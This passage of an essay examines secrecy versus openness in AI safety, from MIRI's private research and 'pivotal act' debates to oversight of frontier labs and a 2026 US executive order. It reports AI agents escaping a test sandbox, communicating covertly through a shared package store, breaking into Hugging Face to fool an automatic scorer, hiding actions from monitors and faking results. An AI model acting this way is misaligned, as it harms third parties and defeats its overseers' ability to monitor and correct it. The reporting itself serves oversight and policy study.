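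This argument for delay is reasonable, but it sets no end date. Codebreakers can ask whether an enemy still uses a cipher, whereas a theorist can always imagine another use for an idea. Soares accepted that the delays might be very long. He also noted that the longer MIRI waited, the less time others would have to build on its results, and the more likely they were to waste effort rediscovering them.

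MIRI also had reasons for keeping its research private that had little to do with danger. It thought time was short, and explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders took time away from research. Soares compared the work to the notebooks of the physicist Michael Faraday, hundreds of pages that James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. He thought most scientists could wait for the condensed version, and few people seemed to want MIRI's unfinished work.

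He also reported that he and his colleagues had been shying away from some ideas because they had not yet worked out whether they were safe to share. MIRI then tried closed rooms and retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside without a long approval process. Researchers said they could think more freely there. Los Alamos had similarly allowed open discussion inside a guarded fence. But MIRI's researchers were reporting on themselves, and people can consider a wider range of ideas without finding any that work.

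MIRI listed in advance the drawbacks it expected from keeping its research private. It would find it harder to recruit and try out new researchers, and it would get less critical feedback from visitors and from scientists elsewhere. Outsiders working on the same problems could not use its insights, and donors could not easily tell whether the work deserved their money. MIRI expected these drawbacks to be substantial but thought its research would still go significantly faster.

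### The failure of 2020

In the same announcement, Soares wrote that none of his colleagues expected the new research to fail soon. A year later, MIRI reported steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results. In December 2020, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* quoted Soares as saying that the project had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Some staff left, others tried to rescue the project, and the rest turned to different ideas.

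Soares could not say whether his team had carried out the work badly, the subject was too hard or the theory was flawed. If the subject was too hard, the project would probably have failed in public too. If the theory was flawed, an outside specialist might have spotted the flaw earlier, just as Patrick Philbin spotted flaws in John Yoo's opinion on surveillance when he was finally allowed to read it. If the team lacked some skill, open work might have attracted people who had it. The announcement gave no technical account of what the team had tried, so outsiders could not tell which explanation was right. The failure is therefore weak evidence that secrecy harms research.

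MIRI had an unusual need for critics because its researchers, unlike Bletchley's codebreakers, could not quickly test whether they were right. Soares admitted in 2018 that, for the moment, people would have to judge MIRI's progress mostly by abstract arguments, with little support from working demonstrations. The researchers had to rely largely on their own sense that they were becoming less confused.

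Donors could have stopped the work by withholding money, but few of them could have known much about it. MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020. It had received about $6.4 million that year, more than two-thirds of it from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that the secrecy evidently did not deter. MIRI's leaders deserve credit for announcing the failure themselves, about three years after the work began, when nobody outside could have proved it.

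Other people also lost the chance to build on the research. MIRI published some of its work from the same period, including infra-Bayesianism, a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel about reasoning when the truth may not be among the possibilities the reasoner has considered. Anyone could criticise or extend that theory. But a new group that wanted to replace gradient descent with something easier to understand could not learn from the announcement which approaches MIRI had already abandoned. The physicists who withheld papers in 1940 could publish their finished results after the war, but people who have given up on a project have much less reason to write it up.

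### The pivotal act

According to Bourgon, MIRI had long put more hope in using aligned AI to deal with the spread of AGI than in an international agreement. The spread of AGI would be a problem even if a careful group built a safe system, because a careless group could still build a dangerous one afterwards.

Yudkowsky is closely associated with one answer to this problem, the "pivotal act". In the usual version, a small group uses powerful AI once to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous system. The essay *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* explains that the term is defined strictly because people are tempted to stretch it to cover anything useful. For example, a machine that could tell mathematicians which statements are provable would be useful, but it would be only one of many contributions to a large total benefit, and it would not stop anyone from building a dangerous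 AI.

Andrew Critch (2022), in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, set out the argument as he had heard it from dozens of people. He left one assumption unstated, about governments, which Yudkowsky defended in the comments. With that included, the argument runs as follows:

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its developers align it with great care.
2. If the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe one.
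3. Governments will not stop those projects in time.
4. The first group should therefore use its own AGI to stop them, for example by destroying the chips they need.

Some people who said that a laboratory should "melt all the chip fabs" (chip factories) told Critch that they were exaggerating. But he had also met at least a dozen people who seriously believed that AI laboratories should shut down their rivals by force. He said the leading companies did not seem to share this view.

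A group with such a plan would have a strong reason to keep it secret, because rivals and governments would try to stop anyone who announced they were going to destroy other people's computers. The group might have to hide its intention for years while hiring enough people to build the world's most advanced AI.

### Critch's objections and the replies

Critch accepts the first two steps but rejects the conclusion. Most of his objections concern the years before the act. The group would have to hire people who could tolerate a hostile attitude to the rest of the world, so other institutions would not want to work with it. As it grew, its members would start to suspect one another of disloyalty. Some would leave and take the plan with them. Rival companies would then fear for their property and even their physical safety, so they would race harder and take more risks.

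The group might also act rashly once it had a powerful system, because waiting would give others time to stop it or defend themselves. If several groups each decided independently when to act, the most confident would tend to act first. The act would also be dangerous because an AI that obeyed orders to attack other people's hardware might still be deceiving its operators.

Critch wants AI companies to look for help instead. Before a company reaches AGI, it will probably develop other surprising capabilities, which it can demonstrate to influential outsiders who had doubted they were possible. Those outsiders can then help regulate the technology. Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to disable computers in an emergency, such as non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses, but he does not want AI companies to plan this. In a sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he argued that many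 people and institutions could change humanity's course through many separate acts. This would take more coordination but might require less extreme risks.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied that governments had not banned gain-of-function research, in which biologists make pathogens more dangerous. He thought such a ban should have been much easier than stopping AI, because everyone understands why plagues are frightening and there is no giant economic incentive to continue. He also complained that Critch had listed the problems of acting alone without comparing them with the difficulty of getting all the major governments to agree. Wentworth thought a group that aimed to act alone was at least a hundred times more likely to succeed, even allowing for the hostility it would arouse. Yudkowsky called Critch's idea of publicly developed emergency tools "obviously impossible in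 real life" and told him to get gain-of-function research banned first.

Another commenter on Critch's post doubted that plans for a pivotal act would worsen the race much, since companies already had plenty of reasons to compete. That may be true of ordinary competition for customers, but a company that expects a rival to destroy its hardware has a different reason to hurry, and so does its government.

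Wentworth was right to ask for a comparison, but nobody in the discussion had a workable plan for acting alone. One sceptic asked what the group would do after melting the chips, since every government would treat it as an enemy and countries would rebuild their factories. The group would need an AI that could defeat every army, and would then more or less have to govern the world. The sceptic doubted that such an AI would be much easier to make safe than a fully aligned one. Wentworth suggested tiny machines that would keep destroying chips and be very hard to eradicate. The sceptic answered that people would find ways to build chips the machines did not recognise.

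A third commenter described a compromise in which the group would first build a safe AGI, then ask governments to stop the other projects, and act alone only if governments failed. Someone replied that this seemed reasonable but could easily turn into a plan to act alone. The group would decide for itself when governments had run out of time, and no one outside could make it wait.

In a later comment, Wentworth conceded that his prediction about governments had been somewhat too pessimistic, because they had moved slightly closer to stopping AI development over the previous year. He still did not expect a ban. Gain-of-function research may also have been a poor guide to how governments would treat AI. The United States had already restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China, which was costly and disruptive, and it had taken no similar step over dangerous biology.

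### MIRI's turn to an international halt

By then MIRI had also begun to put more hope in governments. After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, it found that officials and the public took the risk of extinction more seriously than it had expected. According to Bourgon, Senator Chuck Schumer opened a 2023 Senate forum by asking the guests how likely they thought AI was to lead to doomsday. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) named public communication and policy as its new top priority. Bourgon thought such efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but less hopeless than any other plan he knew of.

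One colleague dissented in Bourgon's post, saying that MIRI was better suited to research than to public campaigning and should produce technical arguments and safety standards for regulators and company leaders. Either approach required MIRI to be more open than it had been in 2018, because it could hardly persuade a government with reasoning it kept secret.

The institute now proposes a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Members would ban training a model with more than 10^24 total arithmetic operations, and would approve and monitor training that takes between 10^22 and 10^24. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about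 four times the upper limit. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 leading AI chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

The treaty's main practical problem is finding secret projects. Governments would track chips from the factory, watch for unusual electricity use, inspect suspicious sites and listen to whistleblowers. MIRI now wants governments to look for the kind of hidden AI project that a pivotal act would probably have needed.

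The coalition would also restrict research on better algorithms, because these can make an AI system more capable without more computing power. Officials would have to decide which ideas were too dangerous to pursue, much as Breit's committee did, but their decisions would be enforced with legal penalties. Scher and colleagues want to keep these restrictions as narrow as possible. They accept that the agreement would mean giving up some benefits of AI, could expose sensitive information to inspectors and would create some risk of authoritarian abuse.

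They also write that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it. A halt by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

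## Building advanced AI in secret, in companies or in a state project

Governments have not adopted the halt that MIRI wants. Companies keep building more capable AI, much of it out of public view, and some Americans want to move the most advanced work into a closed government project. Either way, a few people would judge whether a system that could affect everyone is safe.

### The case for a closed project

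Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a secret government project in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He expected AGI by about 2027 and AI far beyond human ability soon afterwards. He thought the leading laboratories guarded their work so badly that they were practically giving it to China, and that no start-up should control technology of such military importance. He predicted that the US government would have its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028, with the core researchers in a secure government building.

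Later that year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, quotes this as an example of pressure for more government control. The comparison to the Manhattan Project implies urgency and a great deal of money, neither of which requires the project to be secret.

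Protecting a model's weights is a better reason for secrecy, because anyone who steals them gets the finished system without paying to train it. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND finding that, without government help, it may be impossible to stop a determined state from stealing weights. But a company can secure its weights and still tell the public what the model can do.

Nick Bostrom gave a reason to hide more than the weights in a 2017 article on openness in AI. He warned that sharing code, scientific results and perhaps information about capabilities could make a race closer just before its end. The leader can pause for safety work and still win only if the pause is shorter than its lead. A company that is eight months ahead can spend six months making its system safer and still finish first. If published research cuts its lead to three months, it would lose the race by taking those six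 months. But Bostrom thought openness about safety measures and a developer's goals would probably do good.

### Kokotajlo's argument

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, used to share the worry that openness would intensify the race. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he argued that secrecy was more dangerous, because a small group would probably misjudge its own system, and if it judged correctly, it would have far too much power.

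Kokotajlo guessed that the delay before the public hears about a new capability is typically three to nine months. He expected it to grow once a company had AGI, because companies were likely to divide their staff more strictly for security and would need fewer people who might talk once AI did the research. Company leaders would also have reasons to keep quiet, since they would fear a public backlash, rivals racing harder and a government shutdown. Kokotajlo pointed out that the Manhattan Project was kept secret from Congress partly to avoid being shut down.

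Events in 2026 fit this prediction only partly. Companies kept powerful models for internal use, but they also advertised what those models could do. In September OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that this took about 10,000 coordinated AI agents and 88 hours. Companies that need investors have much more reason to announce their successes early than to announce the faults they find.

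In Kokotajlo's scenario, only the company's leaders, its security staff and a few teams would know what the latest system could do. A few dozen people would have to work out whether it was aligned. A similarly small group of executives and White House officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. This group would also have to decide whether the system should ever lie for the greater good, and whose side it should take if the company and the government disagreed. They might also have to decide whether to spend time and money retraining a system that already seemed to behave well, to make its reasoning easier to follow.

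He expected the company to involve the president to protect itself. A president who first heard of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one who had already approved it would see the whistleblower as a traitor. However, the president could not judge the technical evidence himself, and any outside expert he consulted might leak. Much the same worry about leaks had led the White House to limit legal review of the NSA's surveillance programme, with poor results.

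Kokotajlo thought the most likely outcome was a misaligned system that the insiders believed was aligned. Some alignment failures are easy to correct because the system does nothing to hide them. In others, the system tries to stop people from noticing or fixing the fault. A single failure of this kind could be catastrophic once the system is more capable than its developers and has wide access to their computers.

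He compared the insiders' task with the wartime argument over whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. The physicists could calculate the answer from the laws of physics, but nobody has comparable laws for the goals a neural network will acquire in training. Kokotajlo noted that SpaceX has good physics and detailed simulations, yet its big new rocket still blew up in test after test. The engineers could study each failure and try again. The atmospheric calculation is therefore poor evidence that a small group would judge an AI system correctly.

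If the system did turn out to be aligned, its controllers could use it to take over the government. Kokotajlo also described a more ordinary temptation, which could affect leaders who did not start with bad intentions. If they had made reckless decisions along the way, they might fear being put on trial after giving up power, and could ask their AI how to avoid it.

### Publishing everything except the weights

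Kokotajlo changed his mind about openness mainly because he came to think rivals were already racing about as hard as they could. He also expected the Chinese government to learn what was happening through spies and hackers, whatever American companies told the public. Stalin had known more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. On this view, secrecy mostly keeps information from citizens and independent scientists.

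He admitted that he had thought of openness too simply, as a choice between giving away the weights and saying nothing. His compromise would keep the weights from terrorists but let everyone know what the best systems could do. He proposed several measures:

- Chief executives would say publicly that training AGI in secret was unsafe and unethical, and promise not to do it.
- Once its models reached agreed benchmark scores, a company would publish its best internal results on every capability of interest.
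- At least ten thousand outside researchers would have closely monitored access to every model still in use inside the company.
- The company would publish a safety case and keep it up to date, and employees could criticise it online without asking permission.

He estimated that this would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the search for misalignment. The same few people would still make the decisions, but they would hear from many more critics first.

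Some evidence already suggests that critics can improve on a company's own argument. In May 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed the section on AI research in a risk report by Anthropic and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). For example, the report used a survey of model use that METR thought was weak evidence of the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. A careful outsider can spot ordinary faults like these, provided the company shows its reasoning.

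One commenter on Kokotajlo's essay thought the proposals would give away a lot to rivals. Published scores would show them which research direction works and help them raise money, and access to a model would let them train their own models on its answers. The commenter added that American companies probably do not spy on one another as well as the Soviet Union spied on Los Alamos. Kokotajlo's point about espionage therefore applies more to China than to rival American companies.

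Another participant replied that people in the industry and its investors mostly know what is going on already. The extra speed would also do harm only if the leading company would otherwise have used its lead to work on safety, which can't be assumed. The two largely agreed about misuse. If each researcher were allowed only a small amount of text, a company could have staff check about one transcript in a thousand, with help from AI.

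A third commenter doubted that openness could prevent the concentration of power, because somebody has to choose the goals of a superhuman system and humanity as a whole has no reliable way to do it. A company that went public and tried to run a democratic process might only prompt the government to seize the project. This is a serious gap in Kokotajlo's plan, which makes abuses harder to hide but leaves the choice of goals to the people who might commit them.

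### One project or several

A state project would put all of this in one place. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a note by the research organisation Forethought, examines what would change if one western project replaced several companies.

The companies would stop racing one another, but they would also stop looking for faults in one another's systems. Pooling their chips might put the United States further ahead of China, giving it time to slow down later. But China might pool its own chips in response, and a government that had started the project to beat China would find it politically hard to pause.

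The effect on security is also uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more help from the government. But it would be a more tempting target, so serious attacks might start earlier. If it grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies would have.

Forethought worries most that a single project would concentrate power. Fewer outside experts could expose malpractice, and the project would face no commercial pressure to let anyone else use the best model. It could promise to share access and accept checks, but a government can cancel such a policy, whereas companies share access because they need customers. Forethought's best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good, though it stresses its uncertainty. This guess depends partly on its view that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10 per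 cent. Someone who thinks the risk is much higher might accept more concentrated power in return for a better chance of a pause.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that any state that tries to dominate the world through AI gives its rivals a reason to sabotage it. The rivals would be at the state's mercy if it kept control of its system, and everyone would be in danger if it lost control. They could respond with anything from hidden cyberattacks that spoil a training run to missile strikes on data centres. The paper calls the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

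A project could escape this threat if rivals never noticed it, but that is unlikely because AI on this scale needs enormous data centres. Rivals would probably know the project existed but have to guess how far it had got, and they might attack on a false alarm. To keep the standoff stable, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states make data centres more transparent, put them far from cities and say clearly how they would escalate. Like Kokotajlo, they also want strong protection for the weights.

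### Checks on a state project

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safety features to make a centralised government AGI project less dangerous, but takes no position on whether there should be one. Some of the features would directly address the failures of earlier secret teams.

The main one is a board of technical experts that Congress would give the legal power to approve or reject major steps, such as training a new model or giving an existing one wider permissions. The legislators who heard about the NSA's programme had no such power.

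The project would also halt development if a system crossed a risk threshold defined in advance, and either the technical staff or the leadership could call an emergency pause. The project would need a safety case to continue past each formal checkpoint. Technical teams would give warning by reporting every quarter, whenever a model showed a listed capability, and each time they increased effective compute by a set factor. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. OpenAI had already chosen a factor of two for its own testing, Anthropic four and Google DeepMind six. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a capability to trigger a report well before it is dangerous enough to trigger a pause.

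For emergencies, she suggests copying CRITIC, a 1959 US government system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, it cut the time critical news took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

Staff who disagreed with a safety decision could complain through a protected channel, where complaints would have to be resolved as well as recorded. A surrogate would argue their case so that they could stay anonymous. The law would protect anyone who reasonably believed that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. Szilard's 1945 petition, which had to go through General Groves, shows why the route a complaint takes matters.

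These safeguards are better than anything the Manhattan Project had, but a board inside a secret project still depends on the staff for information. Hastings-Woodhouse partly addresses this with an internal audit and a risk-monitoring team separate from the people who manage the risks. Forethought asks the harder question of what would stop a project from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power. A board can't give much assurance if nobody outside knows that the project has overruled it.

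### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 tested this dispute in practice. OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, to work on ExploitGym, a test of whether they could break into software. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart and off the internet, but some of them used a shared store of software packages as a message board, got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model that the company used only internally.

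OpenAI at first said nothing about its agents' attack on Hugging Face because it did not know about it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reconstructs the dates. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was safe. An internal alarm went off at OpenAI on 19 July. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible, and on 21 July it said so publicly.

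OpenAI acted promptly once it knew. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes earlier trouble, and OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Kokotajlo had worried about leaders who know of a danger and keep quiet. In this case the insiders missed the danger, and Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to disclose the breach publicly.

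OpenAI then asked outsiders to investigate. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI's offices in July and August. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the board and 700 of them joined the attack.

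The investigators also found that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to look for information that would help them fool the automatic scorer, not to steal the answers, as was usually assumed. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to generate the answer to any task, but in their written reasoning they expected the scorer to check how they had got it. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on that check. A company that thought the agents wanted the answers might have responded by hiding the answers better, which would not have addressed the problem.

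OpenAI kept a good deal of control over this investigation. It chose the dates that the researchers could examine, and it excluded earlier incidents during training and its own handling of the affair. It could redact almost any non-public information. The private version of the report contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. METR took no payment, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. The researchers admitted that fear of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their drafting choices, but they stood by their conclusions.

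They also had some protection. They could state publicly that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they said otherwise. When they complained that their data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them more. The public learned more from the result than from OpenAI's own report, which, as Forlini noted, left out the instructions the agents had received.

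Other incidents reached the public through the press. Pistillo and colleagues list a Fortune report that OpenAI had stayed quiet for weeks about agents that used a German wiki as a message board, and a BBC report that an OpenAI agent had infiltrated an Australian government website. Silence after a break-in, unlike the planned delay in coordinated disclosure, keeps the system's owner from looking for the damage.

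By then METR had recorded 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in "embedded evaluators", outsiders who would work inside the company with about as much access as an employee. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Later that month, the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House document that included a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

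The companies and the evaluators soon disagreed about who would control publication. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to a rival. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports. The fear is reasonable, but a trade secret can also be evidence that a model is dangerous.

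An earlier pilot shows how much the terms matter. In July and August, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have let an agent hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the evaluators could not independently say what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

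In October Anthropic gave METR better terms. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and access close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says Anthropic gave up its right to block METR's publications. Anthropic can ask for cuts only in narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture details, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified.

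Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said the comparison weakens Anthropic's case, because large banks get whole teams of examiners and "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Bank examiners also have legal authority, while METR is there because Anthropic invited it.

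OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months, and OpenAI may not redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say if OpenAI refuses to confirm something. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but pointed out that they were getting less than the employee-level access Altman had promised.

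The evaluators also need to be financially independent of the companies. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter against such commercial ties.

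Outside evaluators may learn the most about a company from its employees, but only if those employees feel free to talk. In the autumn OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told CNBC they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). OpenAI disputed this. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but Balesni said his former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

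Kokotajlo had asked for ten thousand outside researchers, and so far a few dozen at most have had this kind of access. Those few can see training data and internal records that his ten thousand would not have seen, so the two plans would catch different problems, though neither would catch everything. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR that it is very hard to learn much from test results about how a model behaves outside the test settings.

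### Disclosure and whistleblower laws

Some disclosure is required by law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally, which is the part of the law closest to Kokotajlo's concern.

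New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice also send the European Commission's AI Office a safety report on each of these models.

A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would not have helped during the week when OpenAI did not know about its own agents' attack. Much of the most sensitive information also goes only to officials, so independent scientists cannot check it.

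California forbids AI developers to punish employees who work on safety risks if they warn the authorities or a responsible manager about a catastrophic danger. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. The protection may not cover an engineer whose job has nothing to do with safety, and it does not extend to warning a private evaluator, who is neither an authority nor a manager. It might therefore do little for an employee in a dispute like the one at OpenAI. New York's general labour law protects workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act.

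### How much AI research AI does

These laws largely do not require a company to disclose how much of its research it has handed over to AI. In November 2026, Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo proposed requiring this disclosure. They define "handoff" as the gradual transfer of AI research from people to AI agents, until no person directs, reviews or authorises it. A misaligned agent could pass its misalignment on to the next model and tamper with the tests meant to detect it.

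AI agents already do most of the routine work. Claude writes more than 90 per cent of the code that goes into Anthropic's systems. By the company's own measure, Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still choose the broad direction and make the major decisions.

Review has moved to AI much faster. Anthropic's automatic monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. The monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, so the platform they cover must produce between 50 and 100 million a week, of which people read roughly one in every one to two million. The monitors exist so that people do not have to read harmless transcripts, so this ratio matters less than how many dangerous ones get through. No company has published a test of its human reviewers.

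Pistillo and colleagues suggest a simple test. Companies would plant known flaws, such as code with a hidden back door, and count how many got past both the monitors and the people. American airports do something similar by projecting images of fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays.

The proposal would also make companies report how long people take to stop a problem. In one incident at OpenAI, the monitor raised a flag within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A sudden rush of flags could cause much longer delays. At 50 transcripts a week, reviewers would need almost two years to read 5,000, although a company would presumably work faster in an emergency.

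Finally, each company would list the decisions that only people may make, such as starting a large training run or weakening the monitoring, and test whether people really make them. A manager's signature is a weak safeguard if the manager nearly always agrees with the AI. In one trial, 86 per cent of people's choices matched the option their AI agent secretly favoured.

Pistillo and colleagues doubt that voluntary arrangements will be enough, so they want a federal standards centre to write the rules and independent assessors to check companies' answers. They point to METR's study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, in which most of the decisive evidence was redacted. A planned check on how much computing power the company devoted to safety was also dropped halfway through.

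They would let companies report to the government in confidence, to the public, or to both. A confidential report would help officials prepare for an emergency, but it would be little use in Kokotajlo's scenario, where the White House knows the secret. Most of the proposed measures are percentages, delays and lists of reserved decisions. A rival could learn little from them about how to build a better model, so companies could publish most of them without much harm to themselves.

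## The US government's undisclosed rules for testing AI models, 2026

Federal officials were already examining unreleased AI models under rules they would not publish when Pistillo and colleagues suggested that AI companies might report to the government in confidence. Officials acknowledge this work, and a public order names the agencies in charge, but they keep secret how they test the models, what they find and which organisations they let use a model early.

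### Executive Order 14409

White House order 14409 of 2 June 2026 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency sixty days to build a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measure a model's cyber abilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. The agencies also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting several other officials.

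In the same sixty days, the agencies had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building counts as covered. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other organisations get it. The developer and the government then choose "trusted partners", who receive the model early so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

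The order classifies the benchmarking process but does not say whether the framework should be secret. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, opposes the order but gives a good reason for hiding the benchmark. An adversary who had it could work out which attacks the government would miss. A developer who knew the exact tests could also train a model to score just below the threshold. Because these are specific ways to misuse the information, the case for secrecy is as concrete here as it was for Bletchley's decrypts.

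According to the order, its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit. Ten days later, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau used a different power to send Anthropic a directive. Within ninety minutes, the company had suspended worldwide access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, later sued to obtain the framework. Its *Complaint* (2026) says nobody had previously used this authority to control access to an AI model. The government first restored access to Mythos 5 for a few trusted partners, without publishing their names or its reasons for choosing them, and lifted all the controls on 30 June.

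*Baffling* (Forlini, 2026) reports that officials and Anthropic strengthened security before the models returned. The government then worked closely with OpenAI before the company released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google said it had given officials early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. It is hard to tell how freely these companies cooperated. They may have wanted the government's help, but they had also just seen it take a competitor's best models off the market in an afternoon.

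### The testing centre's public reports

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, already tested frontier models and published its findings. It had voluntary agreements with AI companies and examined their models before release. The June order does not mention CAISI.

Within days of the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. The Journal's story relied on unnamed sources, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which also describes a fight inside the White House over who would review the most powerful models and how much the public would see. The news coverage prompted a letter from Congress, the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), which describes the instruction as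 one to "cease" publishing.

Officials setting up a classified benchmark have reason to pause the centre's reports while they check that these will not reveal parts of it, but a few weeks would be enough for that. A long or permanent halt is harder to defend, because the centre can report how capable a model is without publishing the test questions. Hickok also objects to the change of agency, from a civilian centre with public-facing work to the NSA, an intelligence agency with a culture built around secrecy.

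### GOLD EAGLE

The order also told the Treasury, with help from the NSA and other agencies, to form a clearinghouse for software flaws together with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse is meant to keep organisations from separately scanning the same software, confirm that the flaws they find are real, decide which are most urgent and help distribute the patches. If it works, it could ease the problem in Anthropic's project, where volunteers received far more reports than they could handle.

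The White House announced the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name GOLD EAGLE. According to the press release, the clearinghouse had already begun collecting and ranking flaws. The release did not name any participating company or give the terms of participation or the programme's legal authority.

Companies that share information about flaws worry about lawsuits. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects them, but its protections were due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed them. A senior official said at the launch that without renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged". In August the Senate voted to extend the protections to 11 December, while the House passed a spending bill without an extension. Legislators had to decide whether to keep the protections for a programme whose terms they had not seen.

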